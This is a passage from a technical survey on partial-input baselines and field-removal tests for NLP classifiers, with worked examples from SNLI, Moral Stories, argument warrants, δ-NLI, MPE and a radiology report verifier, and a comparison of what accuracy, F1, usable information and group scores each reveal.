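Language models show the same problem. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) examines how much distant context helps a model predict the next word. Earlier researchers had shuffled or deleted context words only at evaluation time and seen large effects. O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each kind of alteration and found that many alterations, including some that had looked harmful before, removed almost no information the model could use.

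Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to test-time removal for a somewhat different reason. They accept that if a trained classifier changes its answer when the tester removes something, the removal caused the change. But they argue that the classifier was not trained on such inputs, so its answer may depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a BERT classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. The tester removes each word by replacing it with BERT's mask token, so every test input becomes the same lone mask token. That token never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the tester can learn nothing from the answer about how the classifier reads words.

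The method of removing text also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on SNLI with ten random seeds each and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in the test items. They compared five methods: cutting the tokens out, replacing them with mask tokens, setting their vectors to zero, blocking the network's attention to them, and averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. With RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, the better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points.

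As a remedy, they propose training the classifier on both complete and reduced inputs. Each training batch contains every item twice, once whole and once with at least half of its tokens removed. This raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete inputs by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also nearly eliminated the differences between methods of removal. A tester can then fairly examine the same classifier with or without a field. However, this classifier may use its fields differently from one trained in the ordinary way.

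An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a classifier may use the premise whenever there is one and fall back on the hypothesis only when the premise is blank. Removing a field at test time is the right way to find out what a deployed classifier will do if that field is missing.

Researchers still sometimes judge a dataset by prompting language models with only the hypothesis, without first training them on hypotheses. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark on Southeast Asian cultures, reports such an experiment with two models. On the benchmark's normal set, their F1 fell from about 87% to between 21% and 24% without the premise. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts, because these scores are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. But the models had no chance to learn the dataset's artifacts. A sensible model would also score low if it answered "neutral"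 whenever the premise was missing. If the three labels are equally common, always answering "neutral" gives an F1 of 50% on neutral and zero on the other two, or 16.7% on average.

### Which combinations of fields to test

An input with *k* fields has 2^*k* subsets of fields, including the empty subset and the full input. The best possible score on the empty subset is the majority baseline. Moral Stories has four fields and therefore 16 subsets, so training five classifiers on each non-empty subset takes 75 runs. An input with ten fields has 1,024 subsets, and testers usually choose a design that needs fewer training runs.

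| Design | Subsets to train on | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-field | *k* | What each field predicts alone | Misses fields that matter only in combination |
| Leave-one-out | *k* + 1 | What each field adds to all the others | Misses fields whose content another field repeats |
| Cumulative addition | *k* | What each field adds to those before it | Depends on the order |
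| All subsets | 2^*k* − 1 | Every combination | Cost |

A small artificial dataset shows how these designs can give different results. Each item has an action *A* and a norm *N*. Someone's phone is off (*A* = 0) in half of the items and on (*A* = 1) in the other half. The norm is that phones must be off (*N* = 0) in 80% of items and that they must be on (*N* = 1) in the rest, independently of *A*. The label *Y* is 1 if the action violates the norm and 0 otherwise, so *Y* = *A* XOR *N*.

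| Phone (*A*) | Norm (*N*) | Share of items | Label (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0) | Must be off (0) | 40% | Complies (0) |
| On (1) | Must be off (0) | 40% | Violates (1) |
| Off (0) | Must be on (1) | 10% | Violates (1) |
| On (1) | Must be on (1) | 10% | Complies (0) |

Half of the items are violations, so the majority baseline is 50%. A classifier given only the action can reach at most 80% accuracy, by answering *Y* = *A* as if the usual norm applied. One given only the norm gets 50%, because half of the people comply under either norm. A classifier given both fields can reach 100%.

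Single-field tests would therefore miss the norm's contribution, which leave-one-out tests detect because accuracy falls from 100% to 80% without the norm. In cumulative addition, the credit each field gets depends on the order. The action adds 30 points and the norm 20 if the action comes first, but the action adds 50 and the norm nothing if the norm comes first.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) also shows that a variable that is useless by itself can be useful with others. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from SNLI by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The two words together determine the label, but neither alone helps predict it.

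Duplicate fields mislead in the opposite way. Suppose an item contains a document and its summary, and either is enough to determine a balanced two-way label. A classifier gets 100% accuracy from the document alone, the summary alone, or both. Deleting either field alone causes no loss, so neither seems useful in a leave-one-out test, yet deleting both lowers accuracy to 50%. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not drop until the last of a set of redundant features is gone, so they removed features in several steps, from 10% to 90% of the input.

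A classifier can be more accurate with two fields that look redundant than with either alone. In an example from Guyon and Elisseeff, two variables with independent errors each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. A classifier that uses the sign of one variable is right 84% of the time, while one that uses the sign of their sum is right 92% of the time, because the errors partly cancel.

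Running both single-field and leave-one-out tests catches many such cases, but not all. If the phone dataset contained the norm twice, each copy would score 50% alone and deleting either would not lower the score, so both tests would miss a field that adds 20 points. A tester who can't test every subset should at least remove fields with overlapping content together.

### Measuring a field in bits

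Accuracy registers a field only if it changes which answers are right. Information theory also registers a change in how certain the answer is. Entropy, the uncertainty about a label, is measured in bits. For a label that is 1 with probability *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

In the phone example, *p* is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. The label differs from *A* with probability 0.2, so knowing the action leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The action therefore provides I(*Y*; *A*) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the label. Knowing only the norm leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so I(*Y*; *N*) = 0. But once the action is known, the norm removes the remaining uncertainty, so I(*Y*; *N* | *A*) = 0.722.

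These quantities assume a reader who can use everything in the input. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, point out that encrypting a text leaves its information about the label unchanged, although a classifier can no longer make use of it. They adopt a measure by Xu and colleagues that counts only what a given family of predictors can extract. Call the family V. It might contain every classifier that fine-tuning BERT could produce. If *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the correct label after seeing *X*, and ∅ is an empty input, then

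H_V(*Y*) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*)],

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)],

where E is the average over items and "inf" is the lowest value that any predictor in the family can reach or approach. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*).

To estimate it, the tester trains the classifier twice, once with *X* as input and once with an empty string in every item, and then averages −log₂ of the probability of the correct label over held-out items for each run. When the tester is testing a single field, *X* is that field alone, so the classifier trained on *X* is the same partial-input baseline as before with a different score.

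On SNLI, a label has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of entropy. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that both sentences together gave BERT between 1.06 and 1.31 bits, depending on the label. The hypothesis alone gave between 0.55 and 0.59, and the premise alone gave almost zero. Like the norm in the phone example, the premise is useless alone, but BERT loses about 52% of the usable information without it. The loss appears smaller when measured by accuracy. In the BERT test by Feng and colleagues, dropping the premise removed only 34% of the gain over the majority baseline.

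One reason for such differences is that accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the classifier gave it a high or low probability. Suppose one label is right for 80% of the items, and a field splits the items into two equal groups in which that label is right for 95% and 65%. The best answer is the same in both groups, so accuracy stays at 80%. But the average entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.61 bits, because the field separates the more predictable items from the less predictable ones. Usable information also has the advantage of being zero in every dataset for a field unrelated to the label, whereas the accuracy expected from such a field depends on how common the majority label is.

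To measure what a field adds to others, it is not enough to score each separately and subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make this point about tests of what a neural network's internal vectors encode. If a baseline *B* and a new input *X* are informative about different aspects of the label, the difference between their separate scores can be negative even though *X* adds something new. In the phone example, subtracting the action's information from the norm's gives −0.278 bits. Hewitt and colleagues instead compare a predictor that sees both inputs with one that sees only the baseline:

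I_V(*X* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *X*).

With the action as *B* and the norm as *X*, and a family that can represent XOR, this gives the correct 0.722.

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional measure to a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets. Fifty potentially offensive words gave BERT 0.490 of the 0.724 bits available from the full text. When BERT also received the output of a sentiment classifier, the words still added 0.482 bits, so the sentiment they convey accounted for almost none of their value.

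*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns these measures into pass-or-fail tests, with a tolerance of 0.01 bits for estimation error. A field is "applicable" if it carries usable information alone, and "necessary" if it adds usable information to the rest of the input. A field can be necessary without being applicable, as the norm in the phone example is, so necessity is not always the stronger condition, although Zhang and colleagues call it that. A tester should therefore run both tests.

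The number of bits depends on the family of predictors. A linear classifier, which adds up a separate score for each field, can get at most three of the four rows in the phone example right, or 90% of the items, so it can't use all the information that a more flexible network could. The estimate is also sensitive to overfitting. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds, usable information on the test set was lowest at the end, although accuracy had barely declined from its peak. The models became less certain of the right label well before they started choosing the wrong one.

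### Controls

Deleting a field also shortens the input, which may affect the score regardless of what the field contained. To check for this, a tester can delete an equal amount of other text. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, used this control on prompts for a classifier. Deleting the sentences that stated the annotators' conventions lowered the score by 1.3 points, but the loss was not significant, and neither was the difference from deleting the same amount of other text. Similarly, Hooker and colleagues compared methods for finding the most important pixels with selecting pixels at random, and several popular methods did no better than random selection.

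The tester can replace the removed field with a placeholder. This keeps the format constant, and a classifier trained with the placeholder can learn to ignore it. Hewitt and colleagues use a vector of zeros, but note that any constant will do. The placeholder must be the same for every item. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach depends on the information about the label that remains in the modified data. That includes any trace of the deleted text. For example, if a tester replaced each word of an SNLI hypothesis with a mask token, the number of masks would reveal the hypothesis's length, which is a clue to the label because neutral hypotheses tend to be longer.

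Training is partly random, so one run per subset is not enough. Hooker and colleagues averaged over five runs, and Hase and colleagues over ten. Šuppa and Kopčan used three seeds to optimise their prompts but ran one of their fine-tuned comparisons only once, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Significance tests should be paired, because both classifiers label the same test items. Suppose a full-input classifier gets 80% of 1,000 items right and a baseline gets 78%. Treating these as results on two separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.6 to 5.6 points. But if the classifiers differ on only 40 items, with the full-input classifier right on 30 and the baseline right on the other 10, the paired interval is about 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero. To account for random variation in training as well, Hase and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the test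 items and the trained models. Items that share a source, such as the three hypotheses for one SNLI caption, should be resampled together.

A tester who compares many subsets will find some differences by chance. Šuppa and Kopčan use Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of *m* p-values to be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. For 15 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0033.

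Finally, the partial-input baseline needs as much tuning as the full-input classifier. If the tester tries twenty learning rates for the full input and one for the baseline, the gap between their scores will exaggerate the value of the missing field. Šuppa and Kopčan optimised their prompts because the methods they compared against had already been tuned, though they concede they tuned their own trained baselines only lightly. Each subset of fields should get the same number of trial settings, and the tester should choose among them using validation items with the same fields removed.

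## What have the tests shown when the input has three or more fields?

Adding a field to the input often raises a classifier's score, but the gain may come from a clue in the new field rather than from using the field as intended. In Moral Stories, a classifier that judges whether an action is moral gets 99% right when it also sees what the action led to, because the story writers usually gave good actions good consequences. In a dataset of short arguments, a classifier scored almost as well without seeing the argument as with it.

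### Judging an action with more and more context

Each story in Moral Stories contains a norm, a situation, an intention, two actions that both fulfil the intention, and a likely consequence of each action. In one story, the norm is that it is good to rescue an animal, and Jan wants a dog. She either adopts one from the county shelter, which saves its life, or buys one from a puppy mill, which furthers the mistreatment of animals.

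Emelin and colleagues tried to keep clues out of the actions by telling the crowd workers to avoid morally charged words such as "steal" and "assaulted". Moral and immoral actions both average about 15 tokens, so length is not much of a clue, unlike in SNLI.

Each story yields two items with the same norm, situation and intention but different actions and opposite labels. The majority baseline is therefore 50%, and no classifier can beat it using only the three shared fields. Those fields can help only in combination with the action, as the norm does in the phone example.

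Emelin and colleagues used cumulative addition. They trained RoBERTa-large on the action alone, then with the norm, then with the situation and intention as well, and finally with the consequence. They also divided the 12,000 stories into training, development and test sets in three ways, each meant to make the test harder:

- The norm-distance split groups similar norms into 1,000 clusters and tests on stories from the most isolated clusters, so the test norms are unlike those in training.
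- The lexical-bias split starts from 100 words that are especially frequent in either moral or immoral actions. The test stories have none of these words in their actions, while the training stories have 2.63 on average.
- The minimal-pairs split tests on stories whose two actions differ least in wording.

The table gives accuracy and F1 on the 2,000 test items of each split, in percent.

| Input | Accuracy: norm distance | Accuracy: lexical bias | Accuracy: minimal pairs | F1: norm distance | F1: lexical bias | F1: minimal pairs |
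|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 84 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 80 |
| + norm | 92 | 88 | 87 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| + situation and intention | 93 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| + consequence | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

Given only the action, the classifier already scores 29 to 34 points above the majority baseline. Some of this probably comes from general knowledge about conduct, since a reader can guess that buying from a puppy mill is the immoral choice without seeing the norm. Some comes from the wording, since the same classifier gets 84% instead of 79% on the development set of the lexical-bias split, where a few of the telltale words remain. Adding the norm, situation and intention reduces the difference between the two sets to one point, so those words matter less when the classifier also sees the other fields.

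The norm adds seven to nine points, which Emelin and colleagues take as evidence that the classifier can relate actions to rules. Since the norm predicts nothing by itself, the classifier must be combining it with the action somehow, but the combination could be shallow. In the story about James and his border collie, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and in the moral action James "keeps" the dog on her leash, so matching words would be enough to identify the moral action.

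The situation and intention together add one, four and three points of accuracy on the three splits. Emelin and colleagues added them as a pair, after the norm, so these figures don't show what either contributes alone. The one-point gain on the norm-distance split may also be due to chance, since an accuracy of 92% on 2,000 items has a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

Adding the consequence to the input removes nearly all the remaining errors. Emelin and colleagues explain that workers tended to write happy consequences for moral actions and unhappy ones for immoral actions, so the classifier can rely on the consequence's sentiment. When the researchers removed the norm, situation and intention, leaving only the action and its consequence, accuracy stayed at 98% to 99%. The lexical-bias split doesn't prevent this, because it controls the words in the actions but not those in the consequences.

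A gain from adding a field therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses the field as intended. RoBERTa could have got the score in the last row of the table by recognising negative sentiment in the consequence, without learning to weigh an action against a rule, its circumstances and its effects. A baseline trained on the consequence alone would test this explanation more directly.

Whether the association counts as an artifact is debatable. Emelin and colleagues say that it arose naturally and mostly reflects reality, and a loose dog is indeed likely to annoy someone. But the task is to judge the action by the norm, and an action that follows the norm doesn't always have the better outcome. In one story, a police interrogator treats a suspect with respect and learns nothing. When the interrogator uses waterboarding instead, the suspect talks, though the interrogator can't tell whether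 the information is reliable.

Later users of the dataset have left fields out on purpose. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) drops both the norm and the consequence because they contain the reason for the label. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) withholds the norm to test whether reward models, which score the answers of language models, prefer acceptable conduct when nobody has stated the rule. The reward models are meant to solve the task without the norm, so their ability to do so is not a flaw in this test.

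Emelin and colleagues also had RoBERTa judge whether a consequence belongs to an action. They made the wrong pairs by swapping the two consequences within a story. Every action and every consequence therefore appears equally often with each label, so neither field alone predicts the label. RoBERTa's accuracy was 87% to 90% when it saw only the action and consequence, and 92% to 95% when it also saw the norm, situation and intention.

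A classifier could still use sentiment as a shortcut here, by matching happy consequences with moral actions. On the norm-distance split, RoBERTa judged 84% of actions correctly from the action alone. If it could also tell happy consequences from unhappy ones perfectly, this shortcut would give 84% on the task, not far below the 88% it achieved. Balancing each field separately does not rule out a shortcut that combines two of them.

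### Picking a warrant without the argument

An argument usually rests on an unstated assumption, called a warrant, that connects its reason to its claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a dataset of about 2,000 arguments from news comments, for which crowd workers wrote the warrants. The classifier is given a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, and must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The other warrant would make the reason support the opposite claim.

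In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do, which would mean people had no real choice.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were surprised that the best of their 20 runs of BERT-large got 77% on this task. People without training average about 80%, and the task seems to need knowledge that nobody had given BERT, such as how redirects relate to monopoly. Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was using clues in the warrants, particularly the word "not".

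To measure a clue, Niven and Kao count the items in which it occurs in one warrant but not the other. The share of all items where this happens is the clue's coverage, ξ. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant with the clue is the right one. A classifier that picks the warrant with the clue, and guesses when the clue doesn't distinguish the two, has an expected accuracy of

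ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2.

For "not", the training set has a coverage of 0.66 and a productivity of 0.65, so following the word where it applies and guessing elsewhere gives about 60% accuracy. On the test set, the coverage is 0.77 but the productivity is only 0.52, which gives less than 52%. Relying on "not" therefore helps in training but hardly at all on the test items, and a classifier that does much better than chance on them must be using something else. Niven and Kao found weaker clues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". On the items that were easiest for BERT, it relied less on "not" than two simpler networks did, so it seems to have learned when to ignore the word.

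They then trained BERT on subsets of the fields. The table shows test accuracy in percent over 20 runs, with chance at 50%.

| Fields in training and testing | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Warrants only | 65.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2 | 50.3 | 73.2 |

Neither warrant is right or wrong without an argument to support, yet BERT's best run on the warrants alone got 71%. Niven and Kao account for the other six points by comparing best runs and adding up the gains, which were about four points from the reason and two from the claim. They conclude that clues explain BERT's entire score.

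That sum is weak evidence because gains from separate fields need not add up, and each figure is the best of 20 runs. Adding either the reason or the claim lowers the median result. Extra text can't remove information, so training probably failed in many runs. With all the fields, BERT failed to learn in five of the 20 runs. This is a known problem on small datasets, and this one has only 1,210 training items. Comparing the medians for the warrants alone and the full input is more reliable. The median warrants-only run beat chance by 17.5 points, and the median full-input run beat it by 21.2.

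This result is about the dataset. To test the trained full-input classifier, Niven and Kao negated the claim in each test item, which makes the other warrant the right one, and added these new items to the originals. For example, if the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the reason is still that people can choose not to use it, then the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A classifier that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both versions and gets exactly one of them right, so clues in the warrants, or in the reason and warrants together, no longer help it.

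After training on the original items with every field, BERT fell to a median of 50.5% on this adversarial set, with a best run of 53.3%. Unfamiliar wording is an unlikely cause, since most of the negated claims appeared elsewhere in the dataset. Niven and Kao write that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their conclusion is fair for BERT trained on these 1,210 items, but the result doesn't show what the same network could learn from better data. When they also trained BERT on negated claims, it beat chance, though they attribute this to word combinations across claims and warrants.

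In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) ran similar stress tests on several prominent commonsense reasoning benchmarks and found such problems in most of them.

### Updates without anything to update

Like a warrants-only classifier, the usual baseline for defeasible NLI is given the input with two fields removed. In this task, an update makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely, and the classifier must label the update a strengthener or a weakener. Rudinger and colleagues introduced the task in 2020 with a dataset called δ-NLI, which extends SNLI and two collections of everyday and social knowledge. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), the premise is that a group of people are sitting around a rectangular table, and the hypothesis is that they have a work meeting. The update that the people are toddlers weakens the hypothesis.

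The same update would strengthen the hypothesis that the people are about to throw food. Because an update can strengthen one hypothesis and weaken another, a classifier given only the update should do no better than the majority baseline. But Srikanth and Rudinger report that RoBERTa, trained on updates alone, beat that baseline by 15 points.

The corresponding gain on SNLI was about 35 points. The leak is smaller in δ-NLI, but by less than the raw figures suggest, because a task with two labels leaves less room above the majority baseline than one with three. If strengtheners and weakeners are equally common, the 15-point gain on δ-NLI is 30% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, compared with about half for SNLI. The update-only score also doesn't show how much the premise and the hypothesis each add. Measuring that would take two more baselines, one with the update and hypothesis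 and one with the update and premise. Srikanth and Rudinger used edited examples to study what a full-input classifier does with the context.

Negative wording could reveal an update's label, since a sentence that sounds discouraging is more likely to be a weakener. *DERELAB* (2026), a newer benchmark of defeasible reasoning for language models, checks whether models rely on this clue. A formal procedure, rather than an annotator, derives its labels by following paths through a graph of facts and default rules. In some items, earlier facts have already defeated the hypothesis when a negative-sounding update arrives, so the right answer is that the update has no effect. Other items differ only in that the update sounds neutral. A model that does worse on the negative items is responding to the update's tone.

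### Is one premise out of four enough?

In the Multiple Premise Entailment (MPE) dataset, the premises are four captions of one photograph, each written by a different person. The hypothesis is a simplified caption, either a fifth one for that photograph or one for an unrelated photograph. In *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017) allowed no more than half of the hypothesis's content words to occur in the premises, so that matching words would not be enough to find the answer. The hypothesis-only baseline did no better than the majority baseline on this dataset, so the remaining question is whether the classifier needs all four captions.

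Lai and colleagues had people label each of the four premises separately against the hypothesis in all 1,000 development items. For 21.8% of the items, none of these labels matched the label for the four premises together. In one such item, the premises describe football players facing each other and a defensive player waiting for the snap. Each premise is neutral towards the hypothesis "The team waiting", but together they entail it.

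For the other 78.2%, at least one premise gives the right label by itself, but a reader would have to know which one to trust. Across the whole set, a premise picked at random gives the right label 43.5% of the time, barely above the majority baseline of 40.2% that Poliak and colleagues report for these items. Voting does no better. A majority of the four labels is right for 34.6% of the items, and choosing whichever of entailment and contradiction has more votes, or neutral in a tie, is right for 41.7%.

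The table shows how two networks performed, grouped by how many of the premises, taken alone, had the right label. The sum-of-experts network processes each premise separately and adds up the results. The attention network processes all the premises as one text and attends to their words as it processes the hypothesis. All figures are percentages.

| Premises with the right label alone | Share of items | Sum of experts | Attention |
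|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 62.9 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 66.3 | 70.4 |

The attention network did surprisingly well in the top row, where no premise suffices, and Lai and colleagues suggest that it may partly combine the premises. Another possible explanation is that it seldom answers "neutral". This helps when every premise alone is neutral and none has the right label, because the answer must then be entailment or contradiction. The network got only 32.8% of the neutral test items right, against 75.9% of the entailments and 71.5% of the contradictions.

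Some of the top row may also reflect noise in the labels. On average, only about two of the five annotators chose "neutral" for an item whose final label was neutral. The human labels are good evidence that many MPE items need several premises, but they don't show how well a trained classifier could do with one. Training a baseline on a single caption per item would test that. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that questions designed to combine several facts often need only one, so the baseline is worth running.

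### Small changes in a verifier of radiology reports

Removing a field sometimes changes the score so little that it is hard to tell whether the removal had any effect. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find false sentences in AI-generated chest X-ray reports. The verifier, which is not given the X-ray, reads the sentence, the sentences before it and three fields of context: the indication (why the doctor ordered the scan), the technique (how the image was taken) and the comparison (any earlier scans).

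Thomas and colleagues built two verifiers, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, then removed each context field from the test inputs without retraining. The table gives macro-F1 in percent on 1,465 sentences, with 95% intervals from resampling the test set.

| Test input | 0.5B verifier | Change | 3B verifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 75.1 (72.7 to 77.1) | – | 74.4 (72.2 to 76.9) | – |
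| No indication | 74.1 (71.8 to 76.5) | −1.0 | 73.9 (71.7 to 76.2) | −0.5 |
| No technique | 73.4 (71.2 to 75.7) | −1.7 | 73.7 (71.4 to 75.9) | −0.7 |
| No comparison | 74.5 (72.2 to 76.7) | −0.6 | 74.8 (72.6 to 77.0) | +0.4 |

The figures don't justify Thomas and colleagues' description of the technique and indication as "indispensable". Without either field, macro-F1 stays above 73%, while always answering "false" would give about 34%. Every score in the table also lies within the interval for the same verifier with all its fields.

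The fields could still be useful even though the intervals overlap, since a paired comparison could detect a smaller difference. Removing the technique in the smaller verifier causes the largest drop in accuracy, from 75.2% to 73.7%, a net loss of about 22 correctly judged sentences. That loss would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the removal changed whether the verifier was right on fewer than about 125 sentences in all, and the separate intervals don't show how many changed. Allowing for the six comparisons, and for sentences that come from the same report, would make the threshold stricter.

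Even a significant drop would be ambiguous, because the text was removed only at test time, and a rise is just as hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the larger verifier does better without the comparison section because the section is mostly noise, but a rise of 0.4 points is too small to need an explanation. Only about half of the test reports have a substantive comparison section, so the average dilutes any effect on those reports.

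The verifier isn't given the X-ray in training or testing, so its score is a partial-input baseline for the task of checking a report against an image. It classifies 75% of the sentences correctly, while always answering "false" would get 53%. The labels may explain part of this. Another model marked a sentence as correct if some sentence in the radiologist's own report entailed it, so a true remark that the radiologist didn't make counts as false. A verifier can do well on such labels by learning what radiologists usually write. In five sample reports, the smaller verifier gave every sentence that ruled out a collapsed lung a probability of 0.79 to 0.92, and gave two remarks about mild wear in the spine 0.09 and 0.14. But it also gave 0.92 to a mention of healed rib fractures, so what radiologists usually write probably doesn't fully explain its scores.

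Verifiers of mathematical reasoning show a similar pattern. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that score worked solutions. Removing the problem statement from the input hardly changed the scores, but altering the numbers or disrupting the steps changed them considerably. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly measure a solution's internal consistency, which even a solution to the wrong problem can have.

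## What do accuracy, F1 and group scores each reveal?

Accuracy and F1 measure how often a classifier gives the right label, regardless of which fields it used. A group score can show that a classifier ignores a field, as long as the items in each group differ only in that field and have different correct labels. In the phone example, a classifier that isn't given the norm has 80% accuracy and an 80% F1 on natural data, but a group score of zero.

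### F1 and the majority label

F1 starts from three counts for each label. True positives (TP) are the items to which the classifier correctly gave the label. False positives (FP) are those to which it gave the label wrongly, and false negatives (FN) are those that have the label but got a different one. Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of the label that were right, and recall is the share of the items with that label that it found:

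precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. When precision is 100% and recall is 10%, F1 is 18%, while the ordinary average is 55%.

There are two common ways to combine the labels. Macro-F1 is the plain average of their F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 adds up TP, FP and FN over all the labels and then applies the formula once. If every item has one label and gets one answer, each wrong answer is a false positive for the label the classifier gave and a false negative for the right one. With *C* right answers and *E* wrong ones,

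micro-F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *E* + *E*) = *C* / (*C* + *E*),

which is accuracy. Reporting both therefore adds nothing on an ordinary NLI dataset.

Macro-F1 does add information when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose evidence supports 900 of 1,000 claims and refutes the other 100. The table compares a classifier that always answers "supported" with one that correctly classifies 80% of the claims with each label. All figures are percentages.

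| Classifier | Accuracy and micro-F1 | F1, supported | F1, refuted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" | 90.0 | 94.7 | 0 | 47.4 |
| Right on 80% of each label | 80.0 | 87.8 | 44.4 | 66.1 |

The first classifier, which has learned nothing, has the higher accuracy, but the second has the higher macro-F1. This matters for field-removal tests because a partial-input baseline often predicts the majority label when the remaining fields don't help it choose. The hypothesis-only baseline that Poliak and colleagues trained on Add-one RTE did this and got 85.3% right. Because that dataset has two labels, the baseline's macro-F1 would be only 46%.

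### Why a shortcut can have a high F1

F1 depends only on the predicted and correct labels. Two classifiers that give the same answers get the same F1, even if one uses every field and the other uses only one. Macro-F1 exposes the majority shortcut because that shortcut neglects a whole label, but it doesn't expose most other shortcuts, which work about equally well for every label.

In Moral Stories, for example, the labels are balanced, and every F1 score that Emelin and colleagues report for judging actions is within a point of the accuracy. The classifier that could rely on happy and unhappy consequences had an F1 of 98% to 99%.

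In the phone example, where *Y* = *A* XOR *N* and the usual norm (*N* = 0) applies to 80% of items, a classifier that receives only the action scores highest by answering *Y* = *A*. For the label "violates", 40% of all items are then true positives, 10% are false positives and 10% are false negatives. Precision and recall are both 0.4/0.5, or 80%, and so is F1. The label "complies" gives the same figures, so accuracy and macro-F1 are also 80%. Accuracy is 30 points above the majority baseline, but neither score shows that the classifier has never received a norm.

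### Scoring related items together

A tester can expose this classifier by showing it each action twice, once with each norm. All four combinations of action and norm are then equally common. The answer *Y* = *A* is right under the usual norm and wrong under the other, so accuracy falls to 50%. For each label, a quarter of the items are true positives, a quarter false positives and a quarter false negatives, so F1 is also 50%.

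The group score is the share of groups of related items in which a classifier gets every item right. Here a group is one action paired with each of the two norms. The two items have opposite labels, but this classifier gives them the same answer, so it gets exactly one right in every group and its group score is zero. The table compares this classifier with two others on the same data.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Group score |
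|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the action and the norm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the group score distinguishes the classifier that ignores the norm from the one that guesses. So a group score well below chance is a sign that a classifier gives the same answer regardless of what the varied field contains.

For groups of two, accuracy and the group score together determine how a classifier fails. Let *a* be the accuracy and *g* the group score. The share of pairs in which both answers are wrong is

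*w* = 1 + *g* − 2*a*,

and the share with exactly one right answer is 1 − *g* − *w*. If there are two labels and the items in a pair have different ones, exactly one right answer means that the classifier answered both items alike. Since *w* can't be negative, *g* is at least 2*a* − 1.

Crossing every action with both norms also raises the unusual norm's share of items from 20% in natural data to 50%. The 50% accuracy therefore doesn't estimate how often the classifier would be right in practice. That figure is still 80%, and a tester needs both.

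### Vary the field under test

A group tests whether a classifier uses a field only if that field varies within the group, the other fields stay fixed and the right answer changes. The pairs in Moral Stories test whether a classifier uses the action, but not whether it uses the norm, because both actions in a story share the same norm.

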